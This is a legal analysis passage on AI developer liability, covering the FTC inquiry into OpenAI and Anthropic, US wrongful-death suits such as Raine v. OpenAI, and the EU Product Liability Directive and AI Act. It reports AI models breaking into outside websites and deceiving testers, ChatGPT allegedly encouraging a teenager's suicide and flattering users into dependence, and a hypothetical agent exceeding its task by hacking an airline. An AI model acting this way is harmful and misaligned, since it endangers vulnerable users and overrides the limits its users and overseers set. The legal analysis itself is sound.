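The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency began the inquiry in the summer of 2026 and has confirmed subpoenaing them over possible consumer protection violations. The inquiry followed several incidents in which AI models broke into outside websites or behaved deceptively during tests.

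The FTC sent the demands on 14 October, and each runs to more than 50 pages. They cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to an unnamed source cited in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). Asking for both marketing and safeguards would let the agency compare what the companies told customers with what they did. On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). A spokesperson said that individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic has warned investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

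The FTC uses subpoenas like these to gather evidence before any lawsuit, and they don't mean it has found a violation. The agency has said little else in public, so it is unclear whether it is examining the companies' model specifications. If it does bring a deception case, internal test results could help either side. They might show that a company knew its safety claims were false. But the FTC also expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for factual claims about their products, and a company that advertises its model as safe without testing it would struggle to show one.

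## Does product liability penalise shaping a model or failing to shape it?

Product liability law holds companies responsible for injuries caused by defects in the products they make and sell. It has traditionally offered little to someone like Maria Holt, the bookkeeper in the invented example, who lost her reputation. But families now rely on it heavily in lawsuits over deaths that followed long conversations with chatbots. These families challenge how a company built its model, so they can object to the values and manners it trained in, the safeguards it left out, or both.

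### Design defects and missing warnings

According to Tech Policy Press, a product can be defective because one item was made incorrectly, because its design is dangerous, or because the company didn't warn users properly. Suits against chatbot companies mostly concern design and warnings, since customers generally get the same model.

American courts use two main tests to decide whether a design is defective. Under the consumer-expectations test, it is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. Jurors consider how likely and how serious the injury was, whether a safer design was feasible, what that design would have cost, and what users would have lost by the change.

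California lets a claimant use either test. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a claimant only has to show that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A developer that compared several ways of training its model has evidence for this, while one that released a base model without considering alternatives would have very little.

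*Soule v. General Motors* (1994) limits California's consumer-expectations test to matters that jurors can judge from everyday experience. Jurors probably have no expectations about reward models, but they may well have expectations about whether a homework helper should coach a child through a suicide. Many other states require the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design, but Florida's Supreme Court refused to require one in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015).

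In California, a manufacturer must also warn of dangers that it knew about or could have discovered with the science of the time. A company that tests its model may learn of more dangers to warn about, but declining to test doesn't remove its duty to warn of dangers it could have discovered. A warning also costs much less than retraining a model.

Claimants usually bring both strict liability and negligence claims. A developer's safety work directly helps its defence only against the negligence claim, so the developer can still lose on strict liability.

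### Is a chatbot a product?

Strict liability applies only to products, and courts have long distinguished products from the ideas they contain. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on a mushroom encyclopedia to decide which wild mushrooms to eat, and became so ill that they needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that the publisher was not strictly liable for the ideas in its book. The court accepted that a chart for pilots can be a product, because a pilot uses it as a tool, much like a compass.

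A chatbot resembles the encyclopedia when it explains something and the chart when someone relies on it to do a task. Judge Anne Conway made a similar distinction in May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the case over the death of a 14-year-old user of Character.AI. According to Winston & Strawn, she allowed product claims to proceed if the defect arose from the app's design and not from "ideas or expressions within the app".

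Some of the mother's complaints were about what the characters had said to her son about sex and suicide. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, Conway reasoned that the alleged design defects, including the lack of age checks, had made those conversations possible. On this view, a chatbot's words can be part of how a defect causes an injury, even if the words are not themselves the defect.

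Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes the ruling as an extension of decisions about social media, in which judges looked at how individual features work. Conway decided only whether the claims could proceed. The case later settled, so no court found that Character.AI was defective.

Her distinction is hard to apply to training a model. An age check is clearly part of the app, and a single sentence about suicide is clearly an expression, but training a model to flatter its users influences many sentences without dictating any of them. A claim that the developer rewarded agreement, whatever the user said, looks like a claim about design, while a claim that it taught the model a bleak philosophy looks more like an objection to an idea. So courts may find it easier to treat a model's manner as a design feature than to treat its opinions as one.

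One of the newer suits against OpenAI concerns Charbel Habib's son Mathias, who died at 15. Habib told KQED that ChatGPT had led his son to believe that someone of his character was bound to suffer. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) reports that, by Habib's count, the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. OpenAI can compare ChatGPT to a book if the harm came from a philosophical idea, but the comparison is weaker if the harm came from a system that kept returning a vulnerable child to that idea.

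Conway also let claims proceed against Google, which allegedly built the model underlying Character.AI and helped integrate it into the app. Goldman thinks Conway's reasoning could affect any company that supplies a language model for someone else's product. Google's spokesperson denied that it had created, designed or managed the app or any part of it, according to Courthouse News' *Florida judge rules AI chatbots not protected by First Amendment* (2025). If other judges follow Conway, a developer that supplies a less finished model and leaves another company to shape it could still face product claims.

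### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. In their *First Amended Complaint* (2025), they allege that ChatGPT became their son's closest confidant, gave him technical help with suicide methods and discouraged him from letting his family find out. No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true or whether the behaviour they describe amounts to a product defect.

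The parents say that GPT-4o, the model their son used, had three main design defects:

- **Conflicting instructions.** The Model Spec told ChatGPT to refuse requests for help with self-harm, but also to "assume best intentions" and not to ask users what they intended.
- **No automatic stop.** OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with over 90 percent confidence, but never ended a conversation or alerted anyone.
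- **Features that encourage dependence.** GPT-4o remembered personal details by default, spoke as if it felt sympathy, and tended to flatter and agree with its users.

They also trace how OpenAI's written rules on self-harm changed:

| Date | OpenAI's rule | The parents' objection |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm | None; they want OpenAI to restore outright refusal |
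| May 2024 | Help users feel heard, point them to support, and don't "change or quit the conversation" | OpenAI dropped outright refusal five days before it launched GPT-4o |
| February 2025 | Take "extra care", try to prevent imminent harm, and never encourage or enable self-harm | OpenAI took self-harm off its list of disallowed content and still told the model to keep talking |

The parents describe the 2022 rule as a ban on any discussion of suicide. The wording they quote is narrower. It covers content that promotes or depicts self-harm, and a boy who says he feels suicidal isn't necessarily asking for that. The later rules also contradict themselves less plainly than the parents suggest, since a crisis-line volunteer stays on the phone without encouraging the caller to die. It is harder to say whether a language model can be trained to keep talking to a suicidal user and reliably avoid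 encouraging suicide, but OpenAI's testing is relevant to that question.

The parents also treat the Model Spec almost like computer code, saying OpenAI "programmed" ChatGPT with each new version. But a specification affects a model only through training or instructions. OpenAI could hardly have trained GPT-4o on a document it published five days before the launch, although it may have used earlier drafts. To prove causation, the parents will need records of how OpenAI trained and instructed the model. They say their son's use of ChatGPT rose from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 by April. The February revision falls within that period, but his condition also worsened during it, so the timing alone doesn't show that the revision caused the increase.

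### Using a model's other refusals as evidence

The parents argue that a safer design was feasible because ChatGPT refused other requests. It declined to give a user the full text of *Empire of AI*, a book about OpenAI, because the book was under copyright, and it declined to give Adam a picture of a famous person. The parents say OpenAI could have used equally firm refusals for suicide and chose not to. They had already made this comparison in their original complaint, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

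This is the clearest example in the case of a developer's safeguards being used as evidence against it. If OpenAI had never trained ChatGPT to refuse anything, the parents could not have made this comparison, but they could have made a similar one with a rival's chatbot or with OpenAI's own 2022 rule. OpenAI would also have had to explain why it sold the public a model with no refusals.

The comparison is imperfect because blocking a request for a whole book is easier than recognising a crisis that emerges over months. A refusal also does little harm to someone who wanted a free book, whereas a person in distress may feel rejected and stop looking for help. Under the risk-utility test, OpenAI can argue that outright refusal would have made ChatGPT worse for many users in crisis. The parents can reply that there was a middle course. In September 2025 a group of clinicians recommended that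 ChatGPT respond to suicidal thoughts by immediately saying that it isn't human and can't provide the support the user needs, and directing them to a trusted person or a crisis line.

The parents have stronger evidence about testing. They say OpenAI compressed months of planned safety tests into one week to launch GPT-4o a day before a Google event. They also infer from a later OpenAI report that the company tested the model mainly with single questions. GPT-4o scored 100 percent on self-harm instructions in those tests, but 73.5 percent when OpenAI later tested it in conversations of several turns. If that inference is right, OpenAI relied mainly on single questions to check the safety of a product it had designed for long conversations. On the day the parents sued, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards could become less reliable in long interactions.

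The parents use this admission in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In their design and warning claims, they call the weakening of safeguards a defect that OpenAI should have disclosed. Elsewhere they call it a "distraction" from the decision to drop outright refusal. Claimants may argue alternative theories, but these two lead to different criticisms of shaping. OpenAI chose the wrong values if ChatGPT followed its instructions, but if ChatGPT departed from them, OpenAI chose acceptable values and failed to make them last through a long conversation.

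A base model would not have fixed either fault. The parents want OpenAI to shape its model differently, with firmer refusals, less flattery and more testing. They say some shaping made ChatGPT more dangerous, and a base model would probably have been less able to act as a boy's confidant. But it would also have had no training to refuse technical questions about suicide.

### OpenAI's replies and the later suits

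OpenAI denies that it caused Adam Raine's death. In its answer to the complaint, it said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use, which required parental consent for users under 18 and prohibited bypassing its safeguards. These points could help OpenAI on causation. On design, the parents can argue that a teenager's misuse was foreseeable and that a safeguard that fails after appearing 100 times is poorly designed.

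OpenAI introduced parental controls after the parents sued. Courts often keep evidence of later repairs from the jury, but that rule may not help OpenAI much, because California doesn't apply its version to strict liability claims.

*Raine* is one of twelve California suits against OpenAI now coordinated in one proceeding. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that Judge Stephen Murphy approved the coordination in February and paused the cases until a trial judge took over. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organisation, filed four more suits on 14 October, including one on behalf of Mathias Habib, and expects them to join the same proceeding. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether ChatGPT is a product or whether its design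 was defective.

*Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (June 2026) includes a claim for negligent undertaking. Someone with no duty to protect another person can take on that duty by starting to protect them, and can then be liable for doing it carelessly. Usually the claimant must show that the effort increased the danger, or that someone relied on it and was hurt as a result. For instance, parents might rely on a company's promise to detect signs of a crisis and stop supervising their child's conversations.

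Of the claims in these cases, negligent undertaking comes closest to penalising a developer for trying to make its model safer, because a company that never offered to watch for a crisis has undertaken nothing. That company would still face the ordinary claims about its model's design, however, and a company that does offer protection can limit the risk by accurately describing what its safeguards do.

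### The murder-suicide and Florida suits

People who never used the chatbot can also bring product claims, because manufacturers can be liable to bystanders. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified Soelberg's paranoid delusions and helped direct them at his mother (Fortune, 2025). Like Maria Holt, Adams wasn't the customer and could not have protected herself by choosing a safer chatbot.

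Soelberg's own estate brought a separate case in federal court. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause it because of the state case, but he refused on 13 April 2026 (The Answer San Diego, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). Seeborg doubted that the state proceedings would resolve the federal claims (Courthouse News, *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*). His ruling did not address whether ChatGPT was defective.

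Three suits in Florida concern the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. The widow of a man who died in the attack says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the suits. In September 2026 it argued that it could not have known what the gunman intended and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October it added that a chatbot isn't to blame if a criminal misuses facts it supplied, and that ChatGPT can't be a defective product because it isn't a product (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The widow has replied that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

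OpenAI's argument about factual information is stronger if ChatGPT gave the gunman only information he could have found in a library, and weaker if it encouraged him or adapted its advice to a plan he had revealed. If the argument that ChatGPT isn't a product succeeded, it would end the strict liability claims but not a claim for ordinary negligence, which doesn't require a product. A developer that sold an unshaped model would therefore still have to show that doing so was reasonable.

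Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed in October, so nine state courts may now consider many of the same questions. These suits are mainly about misleading safety claims, but the October complaints also criticise how OpenAI designed its models. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states say that some models flatter users and imitate human emotion to make them dependent, and that users can easily get round some of the guardrails. Like the Raines, the states object both to values that OpenAI allegedly put into its models and to protections that allegedly didn't work. OpenAI's liability remains undecided.

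### The risk-utility test applied to three designs

Suppose three companies each sell a general chatbot to the public. The first sells a base model with no shaping. The second trains its model to keep people talking, and rewards it for agreement and warmth. The third trains its model to be useful, recognise signs of a crisis and direct people to help. The figures below are invented and in millions of dollars a year.

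| Design | Cost of shaping (*C*) | Usefulness to users (*U*) | Expected injuries (*H*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Shaped for engagement | 20 | 160 | 90 |
| Shaped for safety | 30 | 150 | 10 |

One way to put the risk-utility test is to compare the injuries that a safer design would prevent with everything the change would cost. Write *C*′, *U*′ and *H*′ for the safer design. The original design is defective if:

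***H* − *H*′ > (*C*′ − *C*) + (*U* − *U*′)**

Switching from the unshaped model to the third design costs 30 million dollars in shaping, prevents 40 million in injuries, and gives users 50 million in added usefulness. The unshaped model therefore fails the test, and would fail even without the added usefulness.

For the engagement model, the switch prevents 80 million dollars of injuries. It costs another 10 million in training and 10 million in lost usefulness, because some users enjoyed the flattery. The engagement model therefore fails by 60 million dollars, the same margin as the unshaped model, even though it is more useful and the company spent 20 million on shaping it. The company may also lose revenue if people talk to its chatbot less, but that loss shouldn't count against the switch, because a seller's profit isn't a benefit to users.

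The third company could also be liable. Suppose it tested the model only with single questions, when tests of long conversations would have cost 2 million dollars and led to fixes that prevented 6 million dollars of injuries. The model is defective without those fixes, even though it is far safer than its competitors. A claimant might also argue that the company should have made the model refuse every conversation about distress. If that change would prevent 5 million dollars of injuries but cost users 30 million dollars in usefulness, the company doesn't need to make it.

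The comparison shows why the amount of shaping matters less than which values a company chose and how well it tested them. The second company shaped its model extensively and has the most dangerous product. The third did slightly more work, and its product causes a ninth as many injuries. Juries don't calculate like this, though, and nobody could measure the figures so exactly. The claimant must also show that the defect caused the particular injury.

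Under the consumer-expectations test, the result could depend on how a company markets the model. A company that sells a base model to researchers as a raw text predictor hasn't led them to expect much safety. If it sells the same model to families as a friendly assistant, they will expect it not to help a child plan a suicide. An unshaped model might therefore pass the test in a specialist market, but being unshaped gives it no special protection when sold to the public.

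Advertising matters for the shaped models too. The Raines argue that consumers could not have foreseen the danger partly because OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as having built-in safeguards. A company's safety promises can raise its customers' expectations, but the company could train its model the same way without making those promises.

### Does the ability to steer raise the standard for everyone?

A subtler argument that product liability discourages shaping is that each successful safeguard makes a safer design look feasible. Once one developer shows that training can prevent some harm, claimants can cite that training against any developer that hasn't adopted it, including the developer that invented it if its other products lack it. Companies that expect this might choose not to research which safeguards are possible.

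American law works roughly this way. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for losing two barges in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may lag in adopting a useful device. So if a group of developers all declined to shape their models, that shared custom would not be a complete defence.

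The higher standard gives a company little reason to avoid shaping its models while its competitors shape theirs, because plaintiffs could still use the competitors' products as evidence against it. Companies do have an incentive to hold back together, but that would be hard to sustain when they compete for customers who want obedient, well-mannered assistants and when university researchers publish safety methods that anyone can use.

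California juries consider whether a safer design was feasible when the manufacturer made the product, so a training method invented in 2026 doesn't mean that a model made in 2024 was defective then. Chatbots complicate this rule because developers keep supplying them from their own servers. If OpenAI kept offering an old model after it had a safer one, a claimant could argue that the company was making a new decision each day to supply the old model.

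The incentive not to publish is more serious. The Raines learned that GPT-4o had scored 73.5 percent in longer conversations because OpenAI published the result when it released GPT-5. Its better test of the new model had also exposed GPT-4o's weakness. OpenAI could have withheld the figure, although the Raines might still have obtained it by demanding documents in the lawsuit. Product liability can thus make a company more cautious about disclosing comparisons between its models without giving it a reason to stop improving them.

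A rising standard can also be unfair to small developers. A safeguard that a large company can afford might cost a small one more than its model earns. The risk-utility test allows for cost to some extent, but a jury that has heard about a child's death may be unsympathetic to the argument that a proven safeguard was too expensive.

### Can a developer blame the model or the user?

California has restricted a defence that a developer that did little shaping might raise, namely that its model learned the harmful behaviour by itself. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

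Under the statute, a claimant must still prove a defect or negligence, and a defendant can still dispute causation, argue that it could not have foreseen the harm, or blame another person. OpenAI could argue, for instance, that it had no reason to expect an entirely new way round its safeguards, but it could not avoid liability by claiming that ChatGPT acted alone. OpenAI may also dispute whether the statute applies to the Raines' case, because they sued before it took effect.

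The statute bars the defence that a model acted autonomously, which slightly weakens the case for leaving a model unshaped. That defence sounds most plausible when a company has written no rules and trained no particular conduct. Without the statute, a developer might have benefited from knowing little about why its model behaved as it did. The statute also covers companies that modify someone else's model, so a business that removes safeguards can't blame the model's autonomy for the result.

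A developer might instead argue that the user took the action. The Ninth Circuit accepted a version of this argument in August 2026 in Amazon's case against Perplexity, an AI company. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an optional AI agent that can shop for a customer. Amazon said Perplexity was violating the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a trial judge temporarily barred the agent from buying things on Amazon's site.

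The appeals court lifted the ban because it found Amazon unlikely to prove that the tool had "accessed" its servers as the law requires (Law360, *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). It reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, accesses a site through the agent (Rijo 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). *Appeals Court Agrees with EFF* (Crocker 2026) welcomes this as a sensible technical reading of the statute. In September the court left its ruling in place (MediaPost 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*).

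On this reasoning, how much Perplexity had shaped its agent doesn't appear to matter, because the person who sends the agent is treated as the one visiting the site. But the court was interpreting one word in a hacking statute, at an early stage of the case, and who accesses a computer doesn't settle who is liable for a badly designed agent. A car manufacturer can be liable if the brakes fail, even though someone else is driving.

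The ruling works better for an agent that does what its user asked than for one that goes beyond the request. Suppose a customer asks an agent to find a cheap flight and it breaks into an airline's computer to get a discount. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) takes the ruling to mean that an AI agent can't violate the hacking law but its user might. But the law's main offence requires intentional unauthorised access, and this customer intended only to buy a ticket. The airline would have a better claim against the developer for negligence. The question would then be whether the developer had trained the agent to respect limits and tested whether it did.

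When a developer runs an agent itself, it has no customer to blame. Iowa's suit against OpenAI includes a separate count over the company's testing of autonomous agents, and the October complaints also cite OpenAI's admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If whoever sends an agent counts as the one accessing a computer, then OpenAI is the one accessing it in its own tests. OpenAI could still deny intending any break-in, but California's statute would bar it from defending a claim there by arguing that the agent acted autonomously.

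## What do the EU's product liability and AI rules make a developer answer for?

The European Union holds AI developers responsible mainly through two measures. The new Product Liability Directive lets injured people claim compensation for defective products, which now expressly include software. The AI Act lets regulators supervise developers and fine them. Both generally apply to a company that supplies a model commercially, whether or not it trained the model to hold particular values.

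A directive sets out what the member states' national laws must achieve. It opens with numbered recitals, which explain its purpose and help courts interpret the articles but don't create duties by themselves.

### Software as a product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a 1985 law. It covers products that a company places on the market or first puts into service after 8 December 2026. (The original text said 9 December, but a May 2026 correction changed the date.) An injured person must prove a defect, the damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

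Recital 13 names AI systems as an example of software, whether they run on the user's device or on the developer's servers. OpenAI's argument in the Florida shooting cases, that ChatGPT isn't a product, would therefore have little chance under the Directive. If a developer supplies an unfinished model to a company that builds it into an app, and a defect in the model makes the app defective, the injured person can claim against both. The model's developer has a defence if the fault lay in the app's design or in instructions from the app's maker.

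The old law still governs products that were on the market before the change. But under recital 40, a product counts as newly supplied on the day an update substantially modifies it. A chatbot launched in 2025 could therefore come under the new rules when its developer replaces the model behind it.

### Which injuries count

The Directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised damage to psychological health), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. Only people can claim, not companies, and they can't claim for property used exclusively for work or for data used even partly for work. If an AI agent wipes a family's photographs, the family can claim the cost of restoring them, but there may be nothing to claim if they can restore the photographs from a backup for free.

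Maria Holt, the bookkeeper in the invented example, could not claim for her damaged reputation or lost job alone. Under recital 24, pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination don't trigger liability by themselves. If the chatbot's accusation made her clinically depressed, she would have an injury the rules cover and could claim the income she lost because of the depression. She would then have to show that a false sentence can be a product defect.

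### Can harmful text be a defect?

That would be difficult, because the European Union also states in recital 13 that information is not a product, and that product liability should not apply to the content of media files or e-books, or to "the mere source code of software". The EU's Court of Justice had reached a similar conclusion under the old law in *Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to treat rheumatic pain by covering the skin with grated horseradish for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice was hurt, but the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

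A developer could argue that a chatbot's answers are information too, even if the program that writes them is a product. Someone who asks a chatbot about back pain and receives the horseradish advice seems to be in much the same position as the newspaper's reader. But a chatbot, unlike a newspaper, composes its advice in response to what each person says. Under Recital 13, software can cause damage "through its execution", and writing answers is what a chatbot does when it runs. Under Recital 32, people can legitimately expect a product's algorithms to prevent hazardous behaviour, and a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm".

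A claim about a pattern of conduct probably has the best chance of succeeding. Parents like the Raines, whose son died after months of conversations with ChatGPT, could argue that the product failed to recognise a crisis. A court would struggle to describe that failure as the content of a digital file. One wrong answer to a factual question is closer to *Krone*. No court has decided this question under the new rules, which don't yet apply.

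Shaping a model's values does little to settle whether its output counts as information or as a design feature of the product. A base model's answer is information to the same extent as a shaped assistant's. Training a model to end dangerous conversations may make its conduct look more like a design feature, but a claimant can also argue that leaving out such training was a design choice.

### How safe must a model be?

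Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The standard is what the public at large may expect. Courts must consider how the company presents the product, how people will foreseeably use it, what its intended users need and whether the product can keep learning after release.

Under the EU's product liability rules, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. OpenAI's notices that ChatGPT makes mistakes helped it defeat Mark Walters's defamation claim in Georgia, but similar notices would help a developer less in a European injury case. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, and recital 31 gives the behaviour of children as an example. A developer can't exclude its liability through terms of use, though a court may reduce the compensation if the injured person was also at fault.

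The provision on learning best fits a system that keeps training after release or adapts to each user, whereas most chatbots' weights stay fixed between releases. The wording of recital 32 isn't limited to products that change over time, though a developer might argue that it is, because the recital deals with learning and unexpected behaviour together. The developer of a base model would struggle to excuse harmful behaviour by saying that it had never told the model how to behave. The claimant would still need to prove a defect, since surprising behaviour isn't always unsafe.

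Article 7 also partly protects developers that improve their models. A product isn't defective solely because a better one exists or because the manufacturer later issued an update. A claimant could still use a safer model as evidence of what the public may expect, but the comparison alone wouldn't prove a defect.

One provision puts extra responsibility on companies that sell products whose very purpose is to prevent damage. If such a product fails to do so, as when a smoke alarm stays silent, the court must take that failure into account. The provision would also cover a separately sold filter for detecting suicidal messages. A general chatbot with built-in crisis detection has other purposes, so the provision probably doesn't apply to the chatbot as a whole.

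### Control after release

Manufacturers can usually avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they placed the product on the market. A developer loses this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. Control lasts as long as the developer can supply updates. If a company launches a safe model in January and an update in March makes it encourage users' delusions, the company can't defend itself by showing that the model was safe at launch.

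A developer that releases open weights can publish a corrected version but can't change the copies people have already downloaded. Its ability to offer updates may count as control. But recital 51 excuses a manufacturer that supplied a security update the product's owner didn't install. Courts will have to decide how far that reasoning protects the developer of a model that thousands of people run on their own machines.

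### Changing someone else's model

A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, becomes a manufacturer too. Where product safety law sets no threshold of its own, the modification must meet both of these conditions:

- It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
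- It changes the nature of the hazard, creates a new hazard or increases the risk.

A change's effect on risk therefore matters more than how much work it took. A firm that strips the refusals from an open-weight model and sells it as a companion for lonely teenagers increases the risk. Only adding refusals usually reduces it, so a firm that does this won't have made a substantial modification unless the refusals create a new danger, for instance by stopping the model from explaining first aid. That firm may still be a manufacturer, because the Directive treats anyone who sells a product under their own name as one.

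Someone who modifies a product isn't liable if they prove that the defect relates to a part the modification didn't affect. This will be much harder to prove for a fine-tuned neural network than for a car with new brakes, because fine-tuning can change behaviour throughout the network.

Under the condition about foresight, removing a model's refusals may not count as a substantial change if the original developer's risk assessment predicted that others would do it. The developer will then find it harder to shift responsibility to whoever removed them. Omitting the prediction to avoid this would be risky, because courts consider foreseeable use whether or not a company wrote it down, and a risk assessment that leaves out an obvious danger is poor evidence of a safe product.

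### Evidence and unknown dangers

Once a claimant has shown that a claim is plausible, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The company may have to compile new documents from its records. Reed Smith expects this to widen access to evidence considerably in countries where claimants have traditionally received little (*EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). Disclosure may include communications with the company's in-house lawyers, which many member states don't treat as privileged.

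The court then presumes that the product was defective in any of three situations:

- The company fails to disclose evidence that it should have disclosed.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or foreseeable use.

Another presumption, particularly relevant to AI, applies when technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove. The claimant then need only show that the defect or link is likely. Recital 48 mentions machine learning and says a claimant need not explain an AI system's specific characteristics to show that proof is excessively difficult. The company can rebut all these presumptions.

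A developer that has documented how it shaped its model can use those records to rebut a presumption that the model is defective. One that never tested its model has little to disclose and little evidence to offer if the claimant shows that a defect is likely. Records can also hurt the developer, since a report that a model encourages self-harm in long conversations would help to prove a defect. But the claimant doesn't have to prove what the company knew, so safety work is much less risky for the developer than in an American case about actual malice.

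Not knowing about a defect doesn't protect the company either. The development-risk defence applies only if no one could have discovered the defect using the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible while the product was in the manufacturer's control. A developer that ran no tests can't use the defence for a weakness that university researchers had already described.

The defence also doesn't cover known defects that nobody can fully repair. Developers have long known that language models invent facts, so a developer sued over an invented drug dosage would do better to argue that the public isn't entitled to expect perfect accuracy.

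### Which countries are ready?

Member states must pass their national laws by 9 December 2026, and many look certain to be late. In August, Reed Smith counted only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025), updated the same month, lists the same three. Twelve others had drafts and seven had taken first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress.

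Germany has since finished as well. Its parliament passed the law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). Austria had consulted the public on a draft, but its parliament still had no government bill on 4 December. In a country that misses the deadline, a claimant generally can't enforce the Directive directly against a private company, but national courts must interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can.

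National laws will still differ after every country has transposed the Directive. Finland will continue to exclude the development-risk defence, so a developer could be liable there for a defect that nobody could have discovered. Finland and Sweden also propose an easier test than "excessive difficulties" for claimants who need help proving their case, although Reed Smith questions whether the Directive allows this.

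The Directive leaves national claims for negligence and other fault in place. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make those claims easier. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused a system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The withdrawal matters most for harms that product liability doesn't cover, such as discrimination by hiring software. Holt would also have to rely on national law, and on how European courts decide who made a chatbot's statement.

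### Duties under the AI Act

The AI Act is a regulation, so it applies without national laws to implement it. It has separate rules for AI systems, such as hiring tools, and for the general-purpose models that companies build them on. A company that develops a general-purpose model and places it on the market is its provider.

The European Commission considers a model general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Since August 2025, the provider of a new model has had to:

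- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give information to companies that build on the model
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content.

A company can do all of this for a base model. The documentation must explain how the company trained the model and what it designed the model to optimise, but the Act doesn't prescribe either.

Providers have further duties if their model poses systemic risks, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission's examples of these risks include threats to fundamental rights and safety, and loss of control over the model. Providers of such models must evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents, keep the model secure, and document any adaptation of it, such as alignment and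 fine-tuning.

The duty to reduce systemic risks comes close to requiring some shaping of a model's values, though a provider can choose other methods, such as output filters or restricted access. An open-weight developer depends more on training, because people who download the model can run it without the filters on the developer's servers. The duty also doesn't cover many of a model's values. A provider has to address a serious risk that its model will help make a biological weapon, but it can decide whether the model should be formal or chatty.

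From 2 August 2026, the Commission can impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The fines don't compensate anyone, but a breach might help an injured person by triggering the presumption of a defect. It would do so only if the rule was a safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury. A missing copyright policy clearly wouldn't qualify, but failing to reduce a systemic risk might. The developer could still argue that the duty to reduce systemic risk concerns large-scale dangers, not one user's injury.

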